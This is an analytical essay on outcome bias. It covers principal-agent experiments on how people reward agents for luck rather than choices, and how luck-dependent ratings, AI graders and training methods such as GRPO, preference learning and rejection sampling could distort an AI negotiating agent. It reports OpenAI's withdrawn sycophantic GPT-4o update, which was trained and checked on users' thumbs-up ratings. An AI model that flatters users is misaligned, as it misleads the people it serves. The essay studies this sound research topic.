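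Principals clearly weren't all alike. Of the 62 whose decisions were usable for these estimates, 42% had an individual weight above 0.9 and 18% had one below 0.1. The other 40% fell in between, so two groups are too few to describe them. A principal doesn't have to be fully biased to reward the dominated lottery. In the 45-cent pair she needs a weight of only 0.05, and at least 82% of principals were above that. This helps explain why the dominated lottery could pay agents slightly better in that pair even if only 66% of principals were fully biased.

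The 66% estimate also depends on the assumption that biased and unbiased principals are equally consistent. Without that assumption, the model fits better and the biased share rises to 80%, but the biased principals are much less consistent. Inconsistency makes the dominated lottery less attractive to an agent. If biased principals rewarded the lottery that had paid more only 85% of the time, they would have to make up more than 81% of principals, rather than 75%, for the agent to gain by choosing the dominated lottery.

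Loewenfeld also reports that 71% of principals who gave their agents a strict incentive favoured the dominated lottery when it usually paid more, even though they chose the better lottery for themselves. That figure excludes principals who rewarded the two lotteries equally often. In the 45-cent pair, 22 of all 73 principals who knew the result (30%) favoured the dominated lottery despite choosing the better one for themselves, compared with 6 of the 68 who didn't know it (9%).

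Most principals were heavily influenced by results, but only 30% encouraged the wrong choice, because a principal can reward good results without favoring either choice. For example, a principal might give the bonus whenever she receives more than €10. In the 45-cent pair, each lottery pays that much in two states out of three, so she rewards luck but gives her agent no reason to prefer either lottery. For most agents, the main harm was probably that choosing well earned them so little, rather than that choosing badly earned them more.

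### Seeing the incentive and acting on it

Agents generally anticipated how they would be rewarded. Loewenfeld paid them for accurate guesses about when they would get the bonus, and their guesses were off by 18 points on average. The average error was 23 points for agents whose principals wouldn't know the result. In the two pairs where the good lottery's advantage was smallest, most agents expected to get the bonus more often for choosing the dominated lottery when it usually paid more. If anything, agents expected too much bias, since their guesses implied a weight of 79% on the result, compared with the actual 59%.

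Most agents chose the good lottery anyway. Across the four pairs and two arrangements of payoffs, agents who expected their principals to know the result chose the good lottery significantly less often in only one of eight cases (68.5%, against 81.6% of the other agents). Even among agents who thought the dominated lottery would pay them better, most chose the good one. Ismagilova and Ploner (discussed in the next section) found no change in agents' behaviour.

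Some agents may have felt they owed their principal a good choice. Loewenfeld can't rule this out, but he calculates that for kindness to explain their choices, many would have had to care more about the principal's money than about their own. He suspects they hadn't thought the problem through. They took about 15 seconds over their first choice, whether or not the principal would know the result. When he later asked what they expected from principals, they took about 55 seconds per pair, which suggests that many hadn't worked this out when they chose. The comparison is imperfect because entering six separate guesses for each pair also takes time.

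Agents chose again straight after stating their guesses, and this time some acted on them. Loewenfeld had also given everyone a seven-question test of cognitive reflection, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. Among agents who thought the dominated lottery would pay them better, everyone who scored zero on the test still chose the good lottery, compared with only 29% of those with full marks. Economics students were also about 30 percentage points more likely than others to act on this belief. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups are small (the 29% comes from 14 observations) and the analysis was exploratory.

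Principals who scored well on the test tended to be less biased. Loewenfeld therefore expects outcome bias to do most harm when sophisticated agents work for unsophisticated principals, such as when fund managers compete for ordinary people's savings. This is plausible, but the experiment may also understate how much ordinary agents adapt to the bias. His agents met each principal only once and didn't learn during the experiment which choices had earned a bonus. A salesman learns over the years what pleases his clients, and can repeat it without understanding outcome bias.

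*Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) planned a larger online experiment to test this. Some agents would stay with one principal and make 15 choices for each of four pairs of lotteries, learning after each choice whether they had earned the bonus. Principals would also see a summary of the incentives they had created and could revise some of their decisions. Changes would suggest that they saw their outcome bias as a mistake. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3* (Loewenfeld, 2025), lists the trial as completed in March 2025 but gave no results as of its last update in February 2026.

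### What the client can see

Loewenfeld's principals always learned what both lotteries had paid, but clients in a negotiation often learn less. In the measured-or-firm choice, holding firm is worth $20 less on average but brings in $100 more if the buyer stays. Suppose first that the seller always finds out what both options would have brought. In the model, if her weight w is above about 0.17, so that 100w > 20(1 − w), she approves of holding firm whenever the buyer stays. An agent then pleases her four times in five by holding firm and only one time in five by making the measured offer.

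But a seller who gets $5,500 usually lacks that comparison, so she may be content with the measured offer every time. Her agent would then be better off making that offer, because holding firm still upsets her one time in five. A seller's outcome bias could therefore push her agent toward either risk or caution, depending on what she learns afterwards.

### When ratings set an agent's pay

Some clients want more risk than others, and a good agent should respect that. Economists ran three experiments with students to test whether biased ratings stop agents from doing so. Each client first chose between a safer and a riskier lottery with the same average payoff. Her agent learned which one she had preferred and then made a similar choice for her. She saw the result and rated him from 1 to 7. They repeated this for 12 rounds, each with a new partner. An agent who ignored his client's preference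 didn't cost her any money on average, but he exposed her to too much or too little risk for her taste.

In one experiment, clients saw what their agent had chosen, and their ratings didn't affect the agent's pay. They rated agents higher for following their preference (5.17, against 4.02 for ignoring it) and for good results (5.63, against 3.91 for bad ones). Even these biased ratings were useful, because agents followed the client's preference more often when the client rated them (75.7% of the time) than when nobody did (66.7%).

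In another experiment, where agents' pay depended on their ratings, clients gave them little credit for following instructions. Agents who followed instructions received an average rating of 4.72, compared with 4.34 for those who didn't. Both experiments also had a version in which clients saw a ranking of other clients' earnings. The ranking didn't show how well an agent had chosen, because chance determined each client's result separately.

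| | Rating gap between good and bad results | Choices matching the client's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings don't affect pay, no ranking | 1.72 | 75.7% |
| Ratings don't affect pay, ranking shown | 1.71 | 66.0% |
| Ratings set pay, no ranking | 1.78 | 76.1% |
| Ratings set pay, ranking shown | 2.64 | 56.5% |

When ratings set pay, the ranking made clients react more strongly to luck, and agents followed clients' preferences much less often. The biased ratings may not explain all of this change, because the ranking also made agents follow preferences less often, by about 10 points, when ratings didn't affect pay, even though it left the rating gap unchanged. The agents saw the ranking too, and it seems to have drawn them directly toward the riskier option.

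The drop was about 20 points when ratings set pay, so biased ratings may explain some of the difference. The agents' behaviour from round to round supports this, because they were more likely to follow preferences after raters had given them credit for doing so. The economists estimate that this feedback accounts for part of the ranking's effect. But the feedback was not randomly assigned, and the two experiments are hard to compare because one was online and the other was in a laboratory.

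The agents' pay scheme is another complication. In each group of 12, the agent with the highest average rating won 80 points (worth €20), and the next three won 60, 40 and 20. The next four got 10 each, and the last four got nothing. An agent certain to finish in the middle would get 10 points, while one with an even chance of coming first or last would average 40. Prizes like these give agents a reason to take risks whatever the clients do. They were the same with and without the ranking, so they can't explain the drop on their own, but they could have made it larger, because a risky choice improves an agent's chance of a top prize more when ratings follow results more closely.

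Many agents also seem to have followed their own preferences. When ratings set their pay and the ranking was visible, they followed the client's preference 73.0% of the time if they shared it but only 38.6% of the time if they didn't. Following her preference barely improved their ratings, and both options paid the same on average, so they had little to lose by choosing what they preferred themselves.

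### When the client can't see the choice

In the remaining experiment, the clients saw only the result, as many real clients do. They could still have inferred something about the agent's choice, because a payoff near the average was more likely to come from the safer option and a very high or very low one from the riskier option. A client who wanted little risk should therefore have been suspicious of a very high payoff, and one who wanted a lot of risk should have taken even a very low payoff as a sign that her agent had done as she wished.

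Clients instead gave higher ratings after better results, whatever their taste for risk. Without a ranking, the ratings were 2.47 after low results, 4.58 after middling results and 5.72 after high results. The clients were not necessarily reasoning badly. The instructions said only that 1 was the worst rating and 7 the best, so some clients may have been reporting how pleased they were with the money.

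The ranking again made clients react more strongly to high results, but this time agents did not follow clients' preferences less often. They followed them 62.5% of the time without the ranking and 66.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence that more biased ratings do not always make agents serve their clients worse.

The overall figures, however, combine two opposite changes. Clients who wanted low risk got it 70.4% of the time without the ranking and 54.4% with it, so clients who wanted high risk must have got it more often with the ranking. Agents would produce this pattern if they took more risk for everyone. The ranking and the prizes could both have encouraged them to do that, even if they hadn't noticed any bias in their ratings.

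### Fines and caution

The threat of a penalty can push agents the other way. In *The Foresighted Outcome Effect*, Lerer (2020) gave 81 students 50 shekels each (about $14.50) to share with a partner. Each student could keep the money safe or invest it, with an even chance of ending up with 80 shekels or 20, so either choice was worth 50 on average. In some versions, the partner could fine the student 10 shekels, either before or after learning how the investment had turned out.

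Among students whose partner had no power to fine them, 75% invested. The share was 67.7% when the partner had to decide on the fine before learning the result, and only 43.3% when the partner would know the result. The possibility of a fine made little difference by itself, and students became clearly more cautious only when the fine could depend on luck.

The students' caution made financial sense if they expected partners to fine them for every loss and only for losses. Investing would then cost a student an average of 5 shekels in fines, out of an expected share of 25. The partners didn't exist, so the experiment measured students' fears rather than how real partners would have behaved. It was also small, and the difference between the two versions with a fine just missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.058), although it met the threshold after Lerer adjusted for age, gender and field of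 study.

Lerer then ran a similar experiment on 44 basketball coaches in Israel, who imagined that they were applying for a job at a top club. They had to decide, for example, whether to replace an experienced star who was having a bad night with a promising young player. Some expected the hiring committee to judge the decision on its merits, and others expected it to know who had won the game. The second group took fewer risks, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.057 on a one-sided test). In both of Lerer's scenarios, the safe option was also the one that left things as they were, so the coaches may have been avoiding change rather than risk.

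In another experiment, partners could reward students instead of fining them, and the students' extra caution disappeared. This suggests that agents become cautious when they can be penalized for a bad result but not rewarded for a good one, rather than merely because somebody will know the result.

### Effort

Outcome bias is also less likely to reward the wrong choice when an agent decides how hard to work. Looking up more prices or calling more buyers rarely makes a sale go worse, so even a principal who considers only the result has no reason to prefer a lazy agent. Loewenfeld makes a similar point about experiments on reciprocity, where people reward or punish others for the way they were treated. In those experiments, one action usually gives the principal at least as much as the other whatever happens, so people reach the same verdict whether they judge the result or the choice.

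Outcome bias could still discourage effort by making rewards more random. Loewenfeld, Rubin and Sheremeta (2016) found that principals who responded to results gave less predictable bonuses, and that agents then worked less. This makes sense if each extra hour is harder than the last, because an agent will stop sooner when extra work does less to improve his chance of a bonus. But Davis and colleagues (2017) failed to replicate the result. They suggested that the groups in the original experiment had happened to behave differently in the early rounds and that these differences persisted.

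The better evidence is still Brownback and Kuhn's finding that punishment discouraged agents who were already doing all they could.

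## Do people judge AI agents by results, and do their ratings reach training?

The agents in those experiments were all people. A client might judge an AI agent less by results because she thinks software follows a procedure she can assess, or she might judge it more harshly because she expects a machine not to fail. Her rating can change how the system behaves only if a developer uses the rating.

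### Letting an algorithm decide

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, tested whether a human agent can avoid outcome bias by letting an algorithm decide. They adapted the Tilburg investment experiment so that the agent could either choose how much of the principal's money to risk or hand that choice to an algorithm. The principal saw the amount and whether the agent or the algorithm had chosen it, and could then raise or cut the agent's pay by up to 50 points. Half the principals did this before learning the result and half afterwards.

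The figures here come from an earlier version of the study, in a thesis by Ismagilova (2023), *Human technology interaction*. That version had 901 online participants in the UK: 400 were principals in the main experiment, 401 were agents, and 100 took part in a preliminary session. Principals who didn't know the result gave an average of 20.6 points. Those who knew it gave 32.4 after a success and 11.4 after a failure. The table shows the averages that Ismagilova's estimates imply for agents who made the choice themselves and for those who used the algorithm.

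| Who chose the amount | Result unknown | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 22.0 | 33.5 | 13.8 |
| The algorithm | 19.3 | 31.4 | 9.0 |

The gap between success and failure was about 20 points when the agent had chosen and about 22 when the algorithm had. Ismagilova found no significant difference between these gaps, but the experiment could easily have missed one. Her standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way on the difference, so using the algorithm could have cut outcome bias by more than half or nearly doubled it.

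Ismagilova also suggests that agents who lost money by their own choice fared worse the more they had risked, while those who used the algorithm did not. The estimates for agents who lost all 100 points fit this. On average, principals fined those who had chosen for themselves about 17 points and rewarded those who had used the algorithm with about 13. But when agents lost 75 points, principals on average rewarded those who had chosen for themselves with 10 points and fined those who had used the algorithm 13. Only 32 agents risked all 100 points and only 41 risked 75, so neither comparison is reliable.

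After a failure, principals tended to agree that they would have paid the agent more if he had made the other choice about the algorithm, whether or not he had used it. They seem to have regretted whichever choice preceded the loss, which would mean that an agent could not protect himself by either using the algorithm or avoiding it.

The agents did not change their behaviour when they knew that principals would see the result. They invested 43.3 points on average, compared with 42.8 when principals would decide without knowing the result, and about half of them used the algorithm in either case. Ismagilova suggests that the rewards may have been too small to matter. The agents may also not have thought about how principals would react, as Loewenfeld suspected of his agents. The algorithm also gave them no clear protection from bad ratings, so they had little reason to use it to avoid blame.

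Applying these results directly to an AI delegate would be a stretch, because the principals were rewarding a person who had used an algorithm, and his decision to use it was part of what they judged. The algorithm was also very simple, since it picked at random from the amounts that 50 people had chosen in the preliminary session. A seller whose AI delegate lost her buyer would be rating the software itself, and she might have bought it because she expected it to bargain better than a person.

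### Blame and lost confidence

Ismagilova cites two studies in which people judged an AI system's decisions directly, one on personnel decisions (Bankins and colleagues, 2022) and one on the allocation of medical resources (Formosa and colleagues, 2022). Both found outcome bias whether a human or an AI made the decision.

Outcome bias may reverse when people blame AI agents. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people generally blamed AI agents about as much as humans or corporations, but blamed an AI agent less when it caused harm than when it avoided harm by luck. Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that people want to avoid a "responsibility gap", because if they blame a machine for serious harm, there may be no person left to answer for it.

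This would matter less for a lost car sale, because a seller can think that software isn't the kind of thing that deserves blame and still give it a thumbs down for losing her buyer. People may also blame AI systems more as the systems do more on their own. In a 2021 study by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, which Ismagilova describes, people blamed robots less than humans, but the difference almost disappeared when they thought of the robot as autonomous. A delegate that closes deals without checking with its owner would probably seem autonomous.

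Researchers have also studied whether people keep using an algorithm after it makes a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost more confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err than they did in a person after seeing that person err. Other researchers have since found that reluctance to use algorithms varies with the task and with how much control people keep. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were willing to use an algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

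A mistake can be a sign of a bad algorithm, so losing confidence after one isn't always outcome bias. But if people reacted the same way to bad luck, they would distort the ratings that a developer collects. Suppose sellers drop an AI delegate after losing one buyer, but would have given a human agent another chance. The unlucky sellers then stop rating the delegate, and later ratings come mostly from sellers whose first sales happened to go well. The average rating could rise even though the delegate bargains as it did before.

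People don't necessarily start out with less confidence in AI than in humans. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) had the same participants decide separately whether to delegate to an AI agent and to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they delegated more readily to the AI. The researchers conclude that people may avoid algorithms largely because they like to decide for themselves. This doesn't contradict the earlier work on mistakes, since a person can readily delegate to an AI agent and still stop using it soon after it makes a mistake.

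When several AI systems contribute to a result, people may also blame the wrong one. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a naval strategy game with two AI advisors. Every minute, one advisor recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and the other how many to use in attack. The players made up to seven decisions before they saw the final score. They changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, and often changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. They tended to blame one of the advisors but could not tell which had given the bad advice.

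The sample was small, and the players were adjusting their own strategy rather than rating a product. But the design shows how a score can mislead. Parakh and Feigh used poorly trained advisors only in the easiest games, so a player who judged the advice by the score could have thought bad advisors were good. A seller could make a similar mistake if one AI system valued her car and another did the bargaining. If the first system set the price too high for any buyer, she might give the second a thumbs down.

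None of these studies followed people who used an AI agent for their own affairs and rated it after good or bad luck. The experiments on personnel and medical decisions make it likely that such users would show outcome bias, but they don't show whether the bias would be stronger or weaker than with a human agent.

### How a rating reaches a model

Users' ratings can affect how a model is trained and whether its developer releases it. Both happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and withdrew in 2025.

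OpenAI then tested the finished update on a small number of users. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings again, along with their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the update's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

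So OpenAI used the same kind of rating to train the update and to check it. This check can't reveal a mistake that most raters share. If sellers gave too much credit to lucky negotiators, a delegate trained on their ratings would probably also do well in a test where other sellers rated it. The developer would need another measure to discover the problem, such as the average surplus over many sales.

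OpenAI's case is unusually well documented because something went wrong. Meta and Cursor have also learned from people using their products rather than from paid raters. Meta has experimented with hearts on chatbot replies, and Cursor has trained its coding assistant on users' responses.

### Ratings before and after the result

Most of these signals arrive before luck has had much chance to affect them. For example, a programmer often accepts a suggested edit before finding out whether it will cause trouble a month later. He may miss a mistake, but later bad luck cannot change a rating he has already given.

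A user may give a thumbs-down right away because the answer looks wrong, or later, after taking the advice and regretting it. A developer can't tell which happened from the click alone. To measure outcome bias in the ratings, the developer would need to know when the user gave each rating and what they had learned by then.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation of the episode, says that the update focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This is a sensible response to flattery, because a user who enjoyed hearing that his business plan was brilliant may feel differently after the business fails. But a business can also fail after good advice. Waiting longer gives users more evidence about the advice, but it also allows more luck to affect how they feel about it. Correcting for flattery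 this way could therefore increase outcome bias.

Rating by results is a bigger problem for some tasks than others. When a coding assistant's program crashes, the code is probably at fault, so a rating based on the result is usually informative. Cursor's expectation that users will increasingly judge whole outcomes is therefore less worrying than it would be for an AI delegate. If a delegate fails to sell a car, it may have made a reasonable offer to an unusually stubborn buyer.

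None of the developers mentioned here describes training a negotiating agent on clients' ratings of finished deals. Participants in Project Deal rated their deals, but in a survey for an experiment. A developer could train an agent on such ratings with existing techniques.

### AI models as graders

A developer can have another AI model read and grade the transcript of a negotiation instead of relying on clients to do it. This would remove outcome bias from the grades if the model judged the delegate's choices by the information the delegate could have had at the time.

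Some graders are instead told to judge agents by results. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes a simple prompt instructing an AI judge to consider whether a phone agent achieved the main objective, "not the path taken". This is reasonable when the task is to set an alarm, since the alarm is either set or not. But a judge of car sales given the same instruction would mark down every delegate whose buyer left, however good the delegate's offer was.

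Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured what happens when a grader learns a result. They had AI agents write tests to detect known software bugs. A good test fails on the faulty program and passes on the fixed one. The agents could run their tests on the faulty program but never saw the fix. Yan and colleagues later used the fix to check which tests worked. Only 208 of the 1,255 attempts produced a working test.

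An AI judge then read the record of each attempt and scored the quality of the work. In random pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful attempt, the main judge scored the successful one higher about 73% of the time. This rose to about 83% when Yan and colleagues also told the judge how the test had behaved on the faulty program. Showing it the correct fix instead made no clear difference.

The judge's scores depended on the result, but this wasn't outcome bias in the strict sense. All 208 good tests were among the 722 that had run and failed on the faulty program, so the result was evidence of quality. Testing for outcome bias would require giving a judge the same transcript with two results that differed only by chance, but Yan and colleagues always told their judge the true result.

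Their study does give a developer a reason to hide results from the grader. The developer already knows how the test behaved and how much the attempt cost. Adding the uninformed judge's score to that information improved the prediction of which tests worked by 0.050, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the informed judge's score instead improved it by 0.056, hardly any more, because that score mostly repeated what the developer already knew. Smaller judges added no improvement that Yan and colleagues could distinguish from zero, so hiding the result from a weak grader won't make it a good judge of the process.

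However, knowing what happened next can help a grader understand an action. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had AI judges rate 2,849 actions by how much each contributed to progress, first without seeing what followed and then seeing more and more of it. In one example, seeing the rest of the attempt helped a judge recognise that some earlier steps were needed to heat a mug. In a negotiation, a grader might similarly learn from later messages that an odd question had been a clever way to find out the buyer's deadline, but would also learn whether the buyer had stayed.

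Some evidence suggests that AI models can be more prone than people to this type of error. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, describes a study by Almeida and colleagues (2024), who repeated an experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. The effects were much larger in language models than in people. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues (2026), in which models judged patients' medical histories differently when they knew the outcome. Neither study concerned the grading of AI agents, but both give developers reason to doubt that an AI grader is free of the bias.

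Nakayashiki's own experiment shows that luck can affect an AI agent even when nobody rates it. Some agents write themselves lessons after each task and read them before the next. Nakayashiki invented 256 situations where an agent had to choose between two tools for a routine job, such as sending invoices. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one version, the agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from this failure. A new session of the same model was then shown the full record of both tools and chose one for the next run.

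Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Part of this effect may have been reasonable, since a recent failure could mean that the tool had developed a fault. The effect was much smaller (about 4 percentage points instead of 18) when the record included a statement that failures were independent. Six models showed a clear effect, and the other five showed a small one at most.

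The wording of the instructions probably contributed. After a failure, the models had separate instructions to give concrete ways to recover, which encouraged them to find something to change. When the same instructions covered successes and failures and allowed the model to write that nothing needed to change, the share choosing the worse tool fell to 3.1%.

Nakayashiki found no comparable effect when the worse tool had succeeded by luck. If an AI delegate kept notes in the same way, it might stop holding firm after losing one buyer, even where holding firm was right, but learn very little from a lucky sale. It would then become too cautious even if no seller had rated it.

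## How would training on such ratings change an AI delegate's strategy?

Training on ratings that depend on luck could make a delegate bolder, make it more cautious, or leave its strategy unchanged, depending on what the ratings measure and how the developer uses them. No published experiment appears to have trained a bargaining agent on clients' ratings of finished deals, so we have to calculate the effect on the measured-or-firm choice (a certain $500, or an 80% chance of $600). Researchers have, however, observed how several of the relevant training methods affect language models and simpler agents.

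### When luck averages out

Outcome bias does little harm if each seller's rating rises linearly with her surplus. Suppose she gives one point for every $100. She then rates the same decision to hold firm 6 if the buyer stays and 0 if he leaves, which is outcome bias in the strict sense if she knew the odds. But the ratings average 4.8 for holding firm and 5 for the measured offer, so the developer can still tell that the measured offer is better.

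Many training methods never calculate these two averages. They compare each attempt's score with a baseline, then make the attempts above it more likely and those below it less likely. If the delegate holds firm half the time, the baseline is 4.9. A firm attempt that succeeds scores 1.1 above it, and one that fails scores 4.9 below it:

average push toward holding firm = 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 4.9 = −0.1

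Training therefore encourages four out of five firm attempts, but discourages the fifth strongly enough to outweigh the other four. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) derives a similar result for tasks that either succeed or fail. On average, training discourages a mistake that makes failure more likely, even though some attempts that include the mistake succeed. This doesn't happen if the agent always makes the mistake, because there are then no attempts without it for comparison.

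The push is small compared with the luck. The surplus from holding firm has a standard deviation of $240, and the difference to detect is only $20. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 240² / 20² ≈ 1,130

rated episodes of each strategy, where an episode is one complete attempt at a sale. Sellers' moods would add further variation and raise the number needed. A company with many users could still collect enough ratings, unless sellers rated as rarely as people leave hearts on messages from Meta's chatbot. At one rating per thousand sales, 1,130 ratings would take more than a million sales.

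*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training a mid-sized model with rewards based on the economics of each deal rather than on client satisfaction. In negotiations it had not seen in training, the model won more than twice as much surplus as much larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4. This is some evidence that training on financial results works in practice, and it shows what training on ratings could achieve if ratings followed surplus.

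Even then, the training method can let luck distort what a model learns. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular way to train language models, has a model make several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes models overconfident when chance affects the result. They trained models to state the probability of uncertain events, using a reward that is highest on average for the true probability. In a simulation, GRPO pushed the stated probability to 99% whenever the true one was above a half and to 1% whenever it was below. Two other methods gave accurate probabilities, as did GRPO without the division. When they trained a small language model to predict the results of real gene experiments, its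 stated probabilities were off by 29 percentage points on average with GRPO, compared with 4 or less for the alternatives.

A delegate with this kind of overconfidence might treat an 80% chance of keeping the buyer as 99%. Holding firm would then seem to be worth $594.

The division could also affect the choice more directly, although Bereket and Leskovec did not test this. A delegate might practise by making several attempts with each simulated buyer. The firm attempts beat the measured ones by $100 if the buyer will pay $5,600, and trail them by $500 if he won't. Dividing by the spread within each buyer's group of attempts makes the $100 lead count as much as the $500 deficit. Training then depends only on how many buyers will pay, which favours holding firm by 80 to 20. If each attempt were with a new buyer and the groups were large, the spread would be about the same in each group and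 training would still favour the measured offer.

### A thumbs-up for a good price

A thumbs-up carries less information than a rating that rises with every dollar. If sellers have all heard that a neighbour got $5,550 for a similar car, and give a thumbs-up only when they beat that price, holding firm would get a thumbs-up from 80% of them while the measured offer would get none. Collecting more ratings would only make the developer more confident in the wrong strategy.

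The same result holds whenever more than 20% of sellers are demanding and the rest are happy with any deal. Holding firm gets a thumbs-up from 80% of sellers, because $600 satisfies both groups and a lost sale satisfies neither. The measured offer gets one only from the second group, which makes up less than 80% of sellers.

The other sellers might instead judge the decision itself, approving every measured offer and never an attempt to hold firm. In that case, if a share f of sellers is demanding, holding firm earns more approval than a measured offer when 0.8f > 1 − f, which happens when f exceeds 56%. As with Loewenfeld's lotteries, the developer needs to know the mix of raters as well as their average bias.

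### Comparing two sales

When a rater compares one sale of each kind and prefers the one that brought in more money, holding firm wins 80 comparisons in 100. A reward model that sees only the delegate's decision, and not the result, records this as a gap of

ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

in favour of holding firm. In the idealised model of training that Shapira and colleagues used, the odds of holding firm then rise by a factor of 4^β, where β is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. A delegate that held firm in one sale in ten before training would do so in 31% of sales with β = 1 and in 88% with β = 3.

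Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what reward models learn in such cases. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's comparisons but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is or what mood she is in. A buyer's secret limit fits the definition too. They proved that the standard method then ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

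Borda count of a strategy = its average chance of winning a comparison with another strategy

If there are only two strategies, this amounts to a majority vote. With more, the winner can depend on which other strategies are in the data. Suppose the developer adds four slightly lower offers, worth a certain $490, $480, $470 and $460. Holding firm beats each of the five certain offers 80% of the time, so its count is 0.8. The $500 offer always beats the four lower ones and beats holding firm 20% of the time, so its count is (4 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.84. The $500 offer now ranks first, although no seller has changed her mind and holding firm still beats it 80% of the time.

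The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. The failure would benefit the seller. Because of it, a developer could also unintentionally reverse the delegate's strategy just by including more timid offers among the comparisons.

A different problem with going by head-to-head majorities is that they can form a cycle, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. Suppose a bold demand brings $700 in 45% of sales and $100 in the rest. It beats holding firm 56% of the time, since it wins whenever it brings $700 and also when it brings $100 and the firm agent gets nothing. Holding firm beats the measured offer, and the measured offer beats the bold demand 55% of the time, so none of the three is best.

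Comparisons are reliable when luck affects every strategy in the same way. If mentioning a car's new tyres adds $20 to the price whoever the buyer is, the delegate that mentions them will win slightly more comparisons, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning ranks options correctly by average value if the variation from hidden context is the same for each option and reasonably well behaved. The measured offer and holding firm violate this condition, because the measured offer's result never varies, while holding firm frequently brings a small gain and rarely a large loss.

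They also proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone. In the car sale, if holding firm brought in $700 instead of $600, it would be worth $560 on average and would be the right choice, but it would still win 80 comparisons in 100. The developer would therefore have the same data in both cases but would need to draw opposite conclusions.

The same rule can make a delegate too cautious. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues labelled options with numbers from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their label. Options from 0.8 upward were equally likely to be worth twice their label or nothing, so their average value was still their label. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than the averages. The Borda count gives a gamble worth 1 on average the same rank as a safe option worth 0.45, because a gamble that fails half the time can't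 win many comparisons, however much it is worth when it succeeds.

A developer could show the reward model the result as well as the decision. This would help only if the comparisons revealed how much worse it is to lose the sale than to miss an extra $100. Raters who always choose the larger sum reveal nothing about that, but real raters are less consistent when the difference is small. If 75% of them prefer a $600 sale to a $500 one and 99% prefer $500 to nothing, the gaps in score are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 99 ≈ 4.60. The average score for holding firm, relative to the measured offer, is then

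0.8 × 1.10 − 0.2 × 4.60 ≈ −0.04

so the measured offer wins narrowly. If 80% of raters preferred the $600 sale, holding firm would win. And if the reward model didn't see the result, holding firm would win even with the first group of raters, by about 60 to 40. Hesitation between similar prices is useful here, because it tells the reward model that the extra $100 matters less than the sale.

### Copying the successes

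Some developers have a model try a task many times, then train it on the attempts that went well. Lambert describes this method, called rejection sampling, as one of the most widely used and least documented in preference training. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a version of it a standard way to train AI agents, and explains that developers leave out failed attempts because the model would learn to copy the errors in them.

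The method would train a bargaining delegate to imitate lucky episodes. If the developer keeps only episodes with a surplus above $550, the delegate will have held firm in all of them, even if it held firm in only one sale in a hundred overall. The training data would leave out the sales it lost by holding firm, so holding firm would appear never to fail.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated this in a simple gambling game. One option always paid 1. Another paid 1 half the time but lost so much otherwise that it averaged −2.5. Past players had chosen each of the game's three options equally often, so the losing gamble accounted for a third of the episodes that ended with a payoff of exactly 1. An agent that copies those episodes will gamble a third of the time:

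average payoff = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

It could have had 1 every time. Having more past games to copy makes no difference, because the proportions stay the same.

Paster and colleagues then trained a Decision Transformer, a model that learns which action usually goes with a desired result. It averaged −0.02 in the gambling game, while a method that estimates the average value of each action scored a perfect 1.0. But the Decision Transformer did better at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, scoring 0.80 to the value-based method's 0.61. Copying successes is most dangerous when a bad action often looks good, as holding firm does. These agents were playing games, so the experiment shows that the problem exists, but not how large it would be for a language model selling cars.

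When the developer filters out failures, the delegate can learn from lucky successes but not from unlucky failures. Nakayashiki found the opposite distortion when models wrote notes for themselves, with bad luck mattering much more than good luck. In that study, after reading a lesson from a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. A test of one model's response to luck therefore may not hold for another.

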